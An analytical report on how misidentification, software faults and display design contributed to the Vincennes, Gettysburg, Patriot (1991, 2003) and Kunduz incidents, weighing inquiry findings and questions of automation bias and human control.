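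Nobody could verify which aircraft had sent the reply. Fogarty mentioned an Iranian C-130 transport whose code might have looked similar, but the C-130 took off at about the time of the missile launch, too late to explain a report made four minutes earlier. Several people also thought they had heard the ship's signals-intelligence room report an F-14, though its staff denied doing so. The supervisor may therefore have been expecting an F-14 before he read the code.

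He did look for the flight in the airline schedule. *The Fog of War*, a later history by the Naval History and Heritage Command, attributes the failure of this check to the dark control room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

A stray transponder code wouldn't explain the reports that the aircraft was descending, but a change of track number might. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while the Sides numbered it 4131. The Vincennes's system recognised the duplicate and kept 4131. Three minutes later, a British ship on the shared data link used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Later analysts have suggested that someone on the Vincennes asked about 4474, thinking it was still the airliner, and got the other aircraft's figures.

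Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no second aircraft ever carried the number 4131, but that doesn't address the later suggestion that a person used the old number, 4474. One detail in his timeline fits that suggestion. An operator who opened track 4474 for five seconds saw a speed of 448 knots, and two of his colleagues remembered the airliner at 445 and 450 knots when it was flying at about 380. But track 4474 disappeared from the system about 40 seconds after he opened it, when, by Fogarty's timing, the height reports reaching the captain were still correct. The reused number might explain a few false memories of speed, but it is a weak explanation for the last reports of a dive.

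The way Aegis displayed height is a more likely contributor. The four large screens at the front of the room showed each track's position, course and speed but couldn't show its height. An operator had to select the track and read its height as a number on a small display at his console. The report doesn't list rate of climb among the items on this display, so he would have had to compare one reading with the next to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

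Most of the descent reports came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who was calling out figures on the commanders' voice circuit. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator may have called out only the range, which was falling as the aircraft approached, and that listeners may have taken it for altitude. Alternatively, the coordinator may have swapped the range and the altitude. A recording of the circuit could have settled the question, but the report does not list that circuit among those the ship was taping.

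The fourth explanation, and the one Fogarty emphasized most, is expectation under stress. He asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the testimony differed so much from the tapes. Drawing on their advice, he concluded that the coordinator, once convinced he was watching an F-14, probably distorted the data unconsciously to fit that belief. The report calls this "scenario fulfillment". The air-warfare coordinator had not finished qualifying for the post. The coordinator thought him weak, took on a leading role himself, and was shouting by the end.

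Some errors of memory were simpler. One supervisor recalled that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet and six miles away. It passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

The stress explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The medical officers arrived after the hearings had closed, and much of their evidence was the same mismatch they were trying to explain. There was also little research to draw on. Kempton (1991) used the Vincennes as her case study in *A Management Proposal for Determining the Effects of Combat Stress*. She thought the subject too complex, and the research too immature, to settle how combat stress affects people using complex displays, and she proposed a plan for studying it.

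The Sides offers a rough comparison. Two men aboard remembered judging the aircraft to be a regular passenger flight, and the ship's captain decided it was no threat. But the aircraft was heading for the Vincennes and would only pass the Sides, which was not in the gun battle. The Sides's captain based his decision partly on what he knew of the F-14's ability to attack ships, so he may not have identified the aircraft as an airliner either. The comparison shows that a crew could watch this aircraft without wanting to shoot at it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of stress.

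### What "functioned as designed" leaves out

Fogarty judged Aegis's performance excellent and wrote that "it functioned as designed". He found no negligence by anyone in the Navy, but thought that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. The findings leaked before publication, and Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the operators had been blamed.

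Yet Fogarty also asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens, and to find a way to make the range gate follow whichever track the operator had selected. Crowe endorsed the report and suggested that the large screens might also show whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending". He recommended more "human engineering" of the displays. He and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had visited a mock-up of Aegis and thought a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest.

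These requests are hard to reconcile with a finding that the system was not at fault. Saying that a system performed as designed only compares it with its specification. Nobody had specified that the range gate should follow the aircraft or that the large screens should show altitude, so neither the gate left at the airport nor the missing altitude was a malfunction. Both could still have contributed to the deaths. Fogarty himself wrote that the Navy's tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft were designed mainly for the open ocean. He added that in the Gulf, ships' weapons could reach further, and often react faster, than their sensors could evaluate a target.

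The engineers also couldn't extract the display data for the captain, his air-warfare adviser or the tactical action officer. Fogarty could therefore establish what Aegis held about the aircraft, but not what these three officers had selected on their screens. If one of them had looked up the old track number, the tapes would not have shown it.

Even perfect recordings would not have shown whether Rogers would still have fired if he had had correct information. Three officers had the same tapes but disagreed about this. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought this report was unlikely to have settled the matter either way.

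Crowe also argued that the F-14 label made no critical difference, because without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. On this view either label was enough to make Rogers treat the aircraft as hostile, so neither passes the but-for test, though both count as contributions under the NESS test. If Crowe was right, the standing order to assume that every track from Iran was an enemy mattered a great deal. Crist said he would have that order corrected.

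But Crowe probably understated the effect of the F-14 label. The regional commander listed it among his reasons for agreeing that the Vincennes could fire. The rules of engagement also required positive identification before a ship could attack, unless the aircraft showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act. A report of an unknown aircraft climbing inside an airway would have given the commander more reason to ask questions.

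These judgements came from inside the chain of command, and Crowe was reviewing a report that corrected his own public statement. The reviewers also disagreed about discipline. Crist reported an administrative censure in his endorsement, but Carlucci directed its withdrawal in a cover memo reproduced in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names the one officer faulted for not adequately verifying what he told the captain.

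*Peril for Pilots* (Squires, 1988) reports the testimony of psychologists who appeared before a House committee in October 1988 and saw the Vincennes incident as a symptom of a wider problem. Richard Pew, who managed a psychology department at an engineering company, warned that people may give a computer's recommendation more authority than it deserves, and that switching between unfinished tasks leads to errors. Robert Helmreich of the University of Texas said that more training under stress might have led the crew to stop and check. Richard Nisbett of the University of Michigan said that such errors "can be anticipated", and that people under stress may treat other people's judgements as fact.

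Nisbett's last point fits the record best. The air-warfare adviser had a display in front of him that would have shown the aircraft climbing. He still passed on reports that it was descending, and told Fogarty that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He knew the men and thought them reliable. His testimony is consistent with Fogarty's finding that people distorted correct data. But if such errors are predictable, "human error" is an incomplete verdict, because designers and trainers could have prepared for them. They could have required a second person to read the height aloud before the captain fired, or put it on a screen everyone could see.

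### Whether Aegis labelled the airliner a fighter

Crootof uses the Vincennes as an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. She writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner with a fighter jet icon, and that automation bias was a primary cause of the shoot-down.

The Fogarty report does not support the first claim. The identification supervisor announced that the aircraft was an F-14, and another operator typed the tag. Aegis had a rule that could automatically mark an unidentified aircraft as an assumed enemy, but it applied to speeds of 1,150 to 2,200 knots, at least three times the airliner's. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. By contrast, the software of the Patriot batteries in 2003 did classify friendly aircraft as missiles.

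The second claim has some merit. The supervisor trusted a reading that his machine did display, with no warning that the reply might have come from the airport. Once the tag was on the large screen, it may also have looked more authoritative than a shout across the room, particularly to anyone who hadn't heard where the tag came from.

But automation bias fits badly as a primary cause. Aegis had the correct civil code and height, and the men who reported a descent were contradicting the data on their consoles. Confirmation bias, reading new information as support for an existing belief, better describes what happened after the F-14 announcement. The distinction affects the remedy, because teaching this crew to be more sceptical of their screens would have been the wrong lesson for the final minute, when one look at the adviser's display could have corrected their mistake.

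### The USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and fired at a second. Houthi forces in Yemen had been launching drones and missiles at American ships, and the jets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. The jet's two aviators ejected and survived. The missile fired at the second jet deactivated before reaching it.

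The Navy published its 152-page command investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes findings of rapid missteps that followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Here the jets appeared on the crew's screens as "unknown" contacts, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), so the crew had no correct identification to ignore. A Navy spokesman told Task & Purpose that the ship had "material deficiencies" in its IFF equipment and in a system for locating and identifying friendly forces.

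The investigators also found human failures. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch had taken over in the control room and didn't know that the IFF system was malfunctioning, but that the watch should still have recognized the jets as friendly from "multiple data points". Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that decision-makers had not received clear word of equipment failures. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage shortly before the shoot-down to let a helicopter land.

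The broken IFF and the handover both look like but-for causes. With working IFF, the jets would probably have appeared as friendly. If the new watch had known that it was broken, they would have had good reason not to read "unknown" as a sign of an enemy. An investigator who stopped at the equipment failure would have missed the need to fix the handover as well.

The Navy's public summary gave less weight to the machine. A statement quoted by Janes lists three contributing factors: too little training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. All three concern people and command, and none mentions the faulty IFF. The Navy said it had taken "appropriate accountability actions", according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. After the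 shoot-down, it also spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

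## Engineering reconstruction: Patriot batteries in 1991 and 2003

Engineers can sometimes work out what a program must have done from its code, settings and inputs, even without tapes like those that let the Vincennes inquiry check the crew's memory. They have tried this with the US Army's Patriot missile system after lethal errors in two wars. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to track an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers, and investigators found a mistake in the software. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and no published inquiry reported a coding error.

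### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud hit an Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Six Patriot batteries were protecting the area's airfields and seaports. Alpha Battery, which covered the air base, had been running for more than 100 hours without a restart and did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the congressional audit office GAO, traced the failure to the way the software calculated time.

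When the radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the software used its velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The system then searched only the range gate, a limited area of sky around that point. Finding the object there confirmed that it was a Scud.

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, so the software had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction (0.000110011...), and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. The computer scientist Robert Skeel worked out the stored value as 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million (Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*). The clock ticks 3.6 million times in 100 hours, so by then the error is:

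3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds

GAO listed how far this would move the range gate away from the missile:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which took about 20 hours. Alpha Battery had been running for about 100 hours. The distances in the table are based on a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second, but elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as about 1,680 metres a second (3,750 miles an hour). At the lower speed the final shift would be about 575 metres, which does not change the conclusion.

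Skeel noticed a gap in this explanation. To follow a missile, the software needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since someone switched the battery on. If the recorded times of both pulses are short by one part in a million, the difference between them is also short by only one part in a million, and the gate hardly moves. Skeel inquired further and learned that programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine when they adapted Patriot for fast ballistic missiles, but had not inserted it in all of the half dozen or so places that needed it. The software was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the full error of a third of a second in the result.

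If Skeel is right, the short registers alone would have done little harm, and the but-for cause was a correction that programmers left unfinished. He doesn't name his informants, and GAO's report doesn't mention the routine, though it records that the Army modified the software six times during the conflict.

GAO's staff reconstructed the failure without a recording of the attack. The only fact they needed about Alpha Battery that day was how long it had been running. They read the programs for surveillance, tracking and engagement, examined the machine instructions that produced the error, and took part in a simulation at the Army's test facility in Huntsville, Alabama.

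Patriot had no internal data recorder. Portable recorders were available, but US commanders chose not to use them because they believed the recorders could make the system shut down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use them. On 11 February, before the attack, the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after the system had run for eight hours.

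Army officials did not use that figure to work out when tracking would fail, because they assumed other users weren't running their batteries that long. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times", but did not say how long was too long. Turning a battery off and on again would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the Scud attack.

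Army officials blamed wartime transport for the delay in the software upgrade. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on how software contributes to military accidents, says instead that the Army gave the upgrade too little priority because its specialists didn't expect the batteries to run for so long. The vague warning supports that explanation, but slow transport may also have contributed.

The arithmetic shows that Alpha Battery could not have tracked the Scud, but it does not show that a working battery would have saved the soldiers. The Patriot project manager claimed success against 70% of Iraqi Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two principal documents did not support his assessment. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) describes the years of dispute over how well Patriot performed. If a working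 battery stopped 70% of Scuds, the clock error was more likely than not a but-for cause of the deaths, but at 10% the soldiers would probably have died anyway.

### A Tornado classified as a missile, March 2003

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the Army's guidance when it first fielded Patriot in the 1980s was not to use automatic mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes that the Army came to rely on automatic mode after using it against Scuds in 1991, because ballistic missiles leave people too little time to manage each step.

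In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF challenge, got no reply and fired in self-defence, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

The British board of inquiry had the Tornado's accident data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. The public account of its findings is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which lists these contributory factors:

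| Factor | What the British board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | Engineers had based them on anti-radiation missiles worldwide, so they were very broad. They should have been much tighter, given the known Iraqi threat |
| Rules of engagement | They were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Training focused on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or false alarms |
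| Autonomous operation | The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider air picture |
| Patriot's IFF procedures | The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about |
| Routing and airspace control | The procedures for returning aircraft did not take account of where the Patriots were and where they could fire |
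| Orders and instructions | The guidance for aircrew on flying without IFF was misleading |

The board did not rank the factors, but it was surer of some than of others. It stated that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented both the classification and the engagement, so the Tornado's failure to reply passes the but-for test. If the crew had waited, the system would "probably" have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The missing Mode 1 codes only "increased the probability of the accident", and even this may overstate their effect. The board thought a power failure was the most likely reason the Tornado did not reply, and if that disabled every mode, the Tornado could not have answered a Mode 1 challenge either.

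Engineers could test the classification criteria more easily than any other factor. The board established that the Tornado's flight profile met the programmed criteria when the aircraft began its descent, so the software applied its rule correctly. Engineers could also run the recorded flight path through tighter criteria to see whether the software would still have classed the aircraft as a missile. The board's view that the criteria contributed is plausible, but the published summary doesn't report such a test, so readers can't check how much difference tighter criteria would have made.

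US Central Command's much shorter explanation was that a failure in the aircraft's IFF transponder had led the Patriot system to misidentify it, and that the Patriot crew had followed procedures without negligence (American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)). On the day that story appeared, the junior defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Caplin (2004)).

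The two inquiries had shared information, so they probably disagreed less about the facts than about which to emphasise. The American statement names the only fault in the British aircraft. The deaths would not have happened without that fault, but very likely they also would not have happened without the broad criteria, because the software needed a rule to label a silent, descending aircraft as a missile. The British list better explains why the men died, and it spreads responsibility across both countries' forces.

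### A false ballistic-missile track, April 2003

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before each shot. A battery could stay in automatic mode and keep tracking, but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot shot down US Navy Lieutenant Nathan White near Karbala as he flew his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home, White had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns.

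Central Command released a summary of its investigation 20 months after the jet was shot down, and The Washington Post described it in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery reported an Iraqi missile to a command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also reported a missile. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The summary did not explain how they had mistaken an aircraft for a missile.

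Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. According to *Machine Failing*, when nearby Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce the trajectory of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. If this happened near Karbala, the second battery's report wasn't independent confirmation, because the same interference could have misled both batteries. Some crews had already seen false tracks. In a press account kept by the AI Incident Database, a reporter embedded with a Patriot battery described "spurious targets" labelled on its screens as incoming ballistic missiles.

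The launch order was a second source of error. The tactical director at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted the launchers prepared, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found White's aircraft while searching for a ballistic missile.

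According to The Washington Post, the order was to launch two missiles. The summary's wording is closer to Hawley's version. As quoted in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report reposted by NBC News Clone, the summary states that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that soldiers violated the proper procedures for obtaining that status.

The order passes the but-for test, since the launchers would otherwise have stayed on standby. But if Hawley is right, the officer who gave it had not decided to shoot. Commanders had introduced standby to add a human decision, but ending standby in effect became a second way to fire, only because the system was still in automatic mode.

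An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought he had enough evidence after the launch to terminate the engagement. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and an obvious example of hindsight bias. Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Why rare errors mattered so much

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas, and none of these missiles caused damage or deaths. The board also examined the two shoot-downs and a third incident, in which an American pilot fired at a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy system.

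It found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for each Iraqi missile the batteries engaged.

When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, even very rare errors can account for a large share of the shots. Patriot batteries shot down a friendly aircraft on 2 of about 41,000 sorties, or roughly one in 20,000. But US Patriot units made only 11 engagements, so those two were 18% of the total. The result was worse for anti-radiation missiles, because none of the nine successful engagements was against one. All nine were against ballistic missiles.

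The Defense Science Board found two other shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air-defence systems also shared too little data, which left a battery on the battlefield "very much alone". The board recommended a new operating philosophy with more operator oversight and control of major actions. It added that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

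### Hawley's study of the crews

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the human factors in the shoot-downs. He was worried about what he called operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry files, interviewing people and watching crews train.

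*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports the results. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it. The team began with what it called undisciplined automation, in which designers had automated functions without working out what remained for the operators or whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but engineers did not fully fix the problem, and the test results didn't reach operator training. Meanwhile, crews learned a culture of "trusting the system without question".

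Hawley concluded that the crews had shown automation bias but had done what the Army taught them to do. He traced the problem to decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The Army's board of inquiry, whose report is classified, had criticised training for emphasising "rote drills". According to Hawley, the board also concluded that the Army should not have entrusted such a lethal system to crews with such limited training.

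The team's findings are good evidence about the crews' working conditions, but weaker evidence about what the crews were thinking. The team set out to explain how the shoot-downs had become almost inevitable, without dissecting each operator's actions again. It inferred automation bias from the outcome, the training and the culture. No experiment measured whether these operators would have rejected a label given by a person. Hawley also had a prior view, having warned the air-defence community in 1992 about relying on automatic mode. But he also criticises his own colleagues in the MANPRINT programme, who he says missed "the elephants in the middle of the room".

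A later test gives his explanation some support. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software written largely to fix the problems of 2003. Crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft, or nearly did, "all-too-frequent[ly]", so the problem was not confined to two unlucky crews. But Hawley reports that these crews were also poorly trained, and he warns that when crews are ill-prepared, nobody can tell whether a bad result reflects the system or its users.

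### Whether the crews could have rejected the label

The inquiries agree that Patriot crews trusted a wrong classification but differ on whether that was an error. Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The British board cited training and doctrine as well as the classification criteria, and the Defense Science Board blamed the operating philosophy. Only the Army singled out one person for failing to intervene, when it recommended a reprimand over the F/A-18 shootdown.

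The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little information with which to question the symbol on their screen. They had tried the obvious check, IFF, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the label. They could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but it could have killed the Patriot crew if the symbol had been correct. They were nominally free to refuse to fire, but nothing in the British summary indicates that they had information that would have justified refusing.

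Accounts also differ on how long the crew had to decide. The British summary gives about one minute, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds for the same engagement. They may be measuring from different moments, but neither explains the figure. In a minute, a crew might ask the neighbouring battery whether it was tracking the same object, but in ten seconds they could do little more than accept or reject the label. A time-stamped record of what appeared on the screen would settle the question.

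The tactical director in the F/A-18 case may have had more opportunity to intervene, since the Army board believed he could have aborted the missile in flight. But the public summary doesn't describe the evidence he was supposed to have noticed, so outsiders can't weigh the board's view against Hawley's charge that it relied on hindsight.

Patriot's mode also affects what the but-for test shows about an operator. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if the operator consents, so the consent is a but-for cause. In automatic mode it fires even if the operator does nothing, so an inquiry has to compare the real operator with one who would have intervened, and it needs evidence that a reasonably trained person would have done so. Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". On that view, the crew's presence in the control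 van is weak evidence of human control, and blaming them would make them the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

One difference between Dhahran and the 2003 shoot-downs is that Dhahran involved a software fault, while the shoot-downs involved a harmful design. *Machine Failing* notes that people usually define a software failure as code that doesn't meet its requirements. The missing calls to the conversion routine at Dhahran were a fault of this kind, because the programmers evidently meant the software to use accurate times. In 2003 the criteria worked as specified, but the specification was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

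An investigator can prove a fault by reading the program. To show that a design was harmful, the investigator also has to describe a better one that engineers could have built and estimate how many more incoming missiles it would have missed. Even the Dhahran case is open to dispute, because Patriot's designers had expected each battery to move often and run for only a few hours at each site, so a manufacturer could argue that the Army had used the system in a way it was not designed for.

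*Machine Failing* argues that military boards tend to avoid examining the design process because their members are usually operators who don't want to implicate senior procurement officials. It attributes Patriot's problems to soldiers' feedback coming too late in development to change the basic design. The 2003 inquiries only partly fit that criticism. The British board did fault the criteria, and the Army's board complained of a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". But the British summary doesn't identify who chose the criteria or record whether anyone had considered narrowing them for Iraq. An inquiry would have to know both to hold designers responsible.

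### What changed, and what evidence was missing

The quickest change came after the second shoot-down, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to ask when a ballistic missile is incoming. Patriot units launched no more missiles in the war, and luckily they faced no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

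The Army later replaced the makeshift use of launcher standby with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement (*Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Crews also began training on situations like those of 2003 and learned to question a classification. The British reviewing commander recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

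Training changed less than the equipment did. By 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and crews still rotated out of their jobs before they became proficient. One institutional reason, according to Hawley, was that the programme manager had to produce a plan to fix equipment defects found in tests, but the Army's independent evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand such a plan from the training command for defects in training. A finding of "human error" was therefore less likely to lead to a fix than a finding of software error, even when the same inquiry had made both.

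The Army board's report and the full Defense Science Board report are classified, and no published account reproduces what the operators' screens displayed. The inquiries also did not publish how often other crews had doubted a hostile label and held their fire. If crews had regularly caught false labels, the two shoot-downs would look more like failures of individual judgement, but if no crew ever had, the human check on Patriot was probably never a working safeguard.

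## Command investigation files: the Kunduz hospital, 2015

An American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in the early hours of 3 October 2015, killing 42 people. The hospital was a trauma centre run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). The crew had a set of coordinates, a spoken description of a building and their sensors, and they fired on the wrong building for about half an hour. No program ranked or classified the target, but several of the errors that people now blame on AI occurred that night. For example, headquarters had about a minute to notice the mistake, and nobody compared the target with the no-strike list.

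Major General William Hickman led the US investigation with two brigadier generals, all three from outside Afghanistan. The team visited the hospital, interviewed more than 65 witnesses and collected over 3,000 pages of evidence, according to the *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, which US Central Command released with a redacted version of the report in April 2016. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan at the time, had given the clearest short account of the findings five months earlier in his *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015).

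### From an early take-off to the wrong building

The Taliban took most of Kunduz on 28 September. The next day MSF sent the hospital's coordinates to several people in the US and NATO chains of command, and US staff correctly entered the location in the no-strike list. American special forces and their Afghan partners then moved into the city. By 3 October the Americans had been fighting for nearly five days and nights.

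On the evening of 2 October, the Afghans said they would clear a former headquarters of the National Directorate of Security (NDS), Afghanistan's intelligence service, and asked for American air support. They believed insurgents had occupied the headquarters. The aircraft assigned to Kunduz was an AC-130, a large gunship that circles its target. It had taken off 69 minutes early, without the usual briefing or the no-strike locations, to answer an emergency call from troops under fire. Those troops turned out not to need it, so it went to Kunduz.

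During the flight, a malfunction left the aircraft unable to transmit video or exchange emails and other electronic messages. The Washington Times (2016) reports that a ground commander had emailed the no-strike list to the gunship, but it never arrived. Nobody used other means to ask the crew whether they had the list, although they could have received the hospital's location by voice.

Near Kunduz, the crew believed someone had targeted them with a missile, and they moved to an orbit about eight miles from the mission area. An air controller with the American ground commander gave them the correct coordinates for the NDS building. But the aircraft's sensors were less accurate at that distance, and the coordinates led the crew to an open field more than 300 metres from the building. A pointing error of 1.3 degrees, for example, shifts the aim by about 300 metres at eight miles, but by only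 about 75 metres at two miles.

The crew looked for the closest large building and found the hospital, about 400 metres from the intended target. The hospital roughly matched the description of the NDS building that the Afghan forces had given the American commander, who could not check because he was at a police compound, out of sight of both buildings. The investigators found that the hospital had no recognised medical symbol that the crew could readily see at night.

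### A correct reading that the crew set aside

The coordinate error ended when the aircraft returned to its original orbit and its grid location system lined up with the NDS building. A sensor operator entered the coordinates again and found that building, The Washington Times reports. The crew therefore had the correct location from the system before anyone fired, but they had matched the verbal description of the target to the wrong building.

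The crew followed the description, which Campbell attributed to fixation on the building's appearance. CENTCOM gives the people on the ground a larger role. In its account, the crew raised the question with the ground commander and his air controller, received another description, and then turned the weapons back to the hospital.

The Kunduz aircrew ignored a correct reading from their aircraft's system, an error called under-reliance. The Patriot crews made the opposite error in 2003 when they accepted a false missile label. The Kunduz crew had some excuse, because the same system had just led them to an empty field and the hospital looked like the building they had been told to find. But distance had made the first reading inaccurate, and the second deserved more trust because the aircraft was closer.

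Whether the crew could have known this depends partly on what their displays showed. If the fire-control screen drew a wide circle of uncertainty around the first position and a small one around the second, they had a clear reason to prefer the second. If it marked both positions with the same cross, the design of the display contributed to the mistake, as the missing altitude did on the Vincennes. Neither Campbell's statement nor CENTCOM's summary describes what the screen displayed.

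Another clue was that the crew saw no hostile activity at the hospital. They needed a rule for when the instruments and the description disagreed, such as holding fire until someone explained the difference.

### What headquarters knew, and when

One minute before firing, the crew told their operational headquarters at Bagram Airfield that they were about to engage, and gave the hospital's coordinates as the target. The headquarters knew those coordinates were the hospital's and had access to the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match. Campbell said the lack of video and messages made the confusion worse, and that staff believed the force on the ground needed immediate protection. He also noted there was no single system for checking proposed targets against the list.

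Firing began at 2:08 a.m. MSF started calling US officials at about 2:19, according to CENTCOM, and Campbell said a call reached an officer at Bagram at 2:20. With fighting all around the city, the people who took the calls did not know at first who was attacking the hospital, and they relayed messages through several levels of command. Campbell said headquarters and the special operations commander realized the mistake at 2:37. By his figures, the strike lasted about 29 minutes, and more than half of that was after MSF's warning.

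The two official accounts differ on how the attack ended. In Campbell's version, the gunship had already stopped firing when the commanders realised what had happened. In CENTCOM's version, the ground commander realised what was happening and halted the strike at about 2:38. The calls stopped the attack only if CENTCOM is right. On either account, relaying the calls faster could have stopped it earlier and might have saved some of the 42 people killed. Neither account gives the times of the deaths, so we can't estimate from them how many people it might have saved.

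### Which equipment failures pass the but-for test

Campbell listed the loss of electronic communications among failures that contributed to the strike "while not the cause" of it. He did not explain how he had drawn that line. The but-for test gives a different answer for each failure:

| Equipment failure or gap | Likely course of events without it | But-for cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Email and messaging lost | The no-strike list reaches the crew, who still have to compare it with the building they have chosen | Possibly |
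| Video link lost | Headquarters sees a large building at night, with no visible medical symbol | Doubtful |
| Sensors inaccurate at eight miles | The coordinates lead straight to the NDS building, and the crew has no reason to look for another | Probably |
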